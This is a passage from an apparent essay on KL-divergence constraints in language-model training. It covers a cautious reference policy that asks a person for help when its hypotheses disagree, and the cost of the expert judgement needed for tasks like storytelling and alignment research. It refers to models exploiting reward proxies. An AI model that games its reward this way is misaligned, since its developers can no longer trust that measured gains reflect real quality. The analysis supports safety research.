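Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. When the hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. As long as the set contains the truth, a KL limit measured from this policy is at least as strict as one measured from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute the policy for a large model. The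 researchers also concede that it could keep an agent from reaching top performance and would sometimes make it ask a person instead of acting. Most developers would therefore see using it as a real disadvantage.

### Work that no program can check

The argument from self-interest is strongest for work where quality is hard to verify. Ye and Benton give diplomacy, moral philosophy and alignment research as examples. Baldo and colleagues argue that counselling and creative writing will still need reward models trained on preferences, because a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. Better automatic checks for mathematics and code won't remove the exploitable proxy from these tasks.

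Substitutes for the constraint are also expensive there. The ratios Ye and Benton report imply that recovering 80% of the gain on stories took around 7,500 expert assessments. At an hour each, that would be about four years of full-time work. A developer who can't pay for that, and can't measure quality often enough to stop training when it peaks, has a selfish reason to limit divergence in advance. That reason lasts only while expert judgement stays expensive, and it supports setting the constraint at the strength that suits the developer's customers.
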